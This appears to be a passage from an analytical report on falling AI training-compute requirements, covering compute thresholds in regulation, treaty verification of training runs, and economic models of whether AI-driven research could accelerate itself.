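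A small model with a high score can still have taken a lot of compute to train. Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the index in August 2026, one point behind a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion parameters, as Willison (2026) noted. If Qwen uses all 27 billion parameters on each token and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, training it took $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, more than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp required.

A forecast based on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have been easier to check, because that index is designed to compare models that took different tests. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* gives the model a score of 144. The model ranked 10th of 142 at its release and now ranks 100th of 242, so many higher-ranked models could be used to check the forecast, but the check would still require their training compute.

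### Compute thresholds

Some laws and treaty proposals use training compute to decide which models need oversight. The European Union's threshold is $10^{25}$ FLOP, and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, also used one. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine how countries could check that no training run exceeds an agreed size. They think an ideal agreement might instead require a safety case, a detailed argument that a system is safe, but they consider safety cases too poorly understood to build a treaty on.

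Under Scher and Thiergart's scheme, a data centre would record what its chips did and show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a banned training run. If the compute needed for a dangerous model halves, the unexplained chip-hours that inspectors can tolerate halve too. Scher and Thiergart name algorithmic progress as one of the core difficulties.

Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but as *The Closing Window* points out, a small cluster that nobody monitors would eventually be enough to train a dangerous model. The paper therefore proposes restricting research as well as training.

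A rough calculation shows how much the rate of decline affects when a single chip would be enough to reach a given capability. One H100 running for a year at 40% utilisation performs about $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. If a dangerous capability takes $10^{26}$ FLOP at first, the requirement has to fall 8,000-fold before that one chip is enough. That fall would take about eight years at 3-fold per year, four at 10-fold and just over two at 60-fold. No reliable data series covers a fall that large for a single score, so the longer extrapolations are speculative.

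Once a dangerous model exists, regulators need the catch-up rate for the most efficient developer, excluding the compute used to train any teacher models freely available to that developer. An average over developers would overstate how much time regulators have. But *The Closing Window* aims to stop anyone from training such a model at all. Before the first one exists, developers have no teacher to copy and no proof that the result is possible, so the relevant rate is that of frontier progress. The paper's range of 3-fold to 60-fold comes mostly from catch-up estimates, which may be too fast for this purpose.

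### Models of AI-driven research

Economists use the same estimates to ask whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up their own improvement without more chips or people. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration. One of the quantities it depends on is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort:

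$$\text{return to research} = \frac{g_A}{g_R}$$

In simple models where AI does all the research, progress accelerates if the return is above 1, meaning that each doubling of research effort more than doubles efficiency. The efficiency gain then supplies more than enough AI labour for the next doubling of effort.

The table divides each estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list by each of two values of $g_R$, both in natural logarithms per year. The first, 0.86, is the growth in research staff used in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The second, 1.08, is a rough weighted average of growth in staff (one third) and compute (two thirds), with the stock of chips growing 3.3-fold per year.

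| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return, counting staff only | Return, counting staff and compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold per year (pretraining, small scale) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold per year (pretraining, large scale) | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold per year (pretraining) | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold per year (all training) | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 10-fold per year (all training) | 2.7 | 2.1 |

The answer therefore depends on which estimate is used. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed model, in which 49% of simulations produce a software-driven explosion. That share is zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning all the other inputs together would remove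 24%.

However, that model requires the rate at which the compute needed to run an AI system falls, since this determines how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can support. The paper starts from an estimate of about 3.2-fold per year for this rate, then averages it with training estimates to get 2.5-fold. Ho's 10-fold figure is above the highest rate the paper considers, which is about 7.5-fold.

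Some of the historical fall in required compute comes from gains that appear only as AI models grow, and an acceleration without more chips would not have those gains. Epoch AI argues that existing models of such an acceleration ignore this and so exaggerate what research effort can achieve. It also thinks many of them assume tooslow a fall in required compute, at 3-fold per year, which has the opposite effect. On balance, it considers an intelligence explosion less likely than it did before.

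Cunningham and colleagues estimate that acceleration would be self-sustaining only if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate the increase at 9% for recent models and think it is rising. To improve the estimate, they ask AI companies to publish the training compute of models released since 2024.
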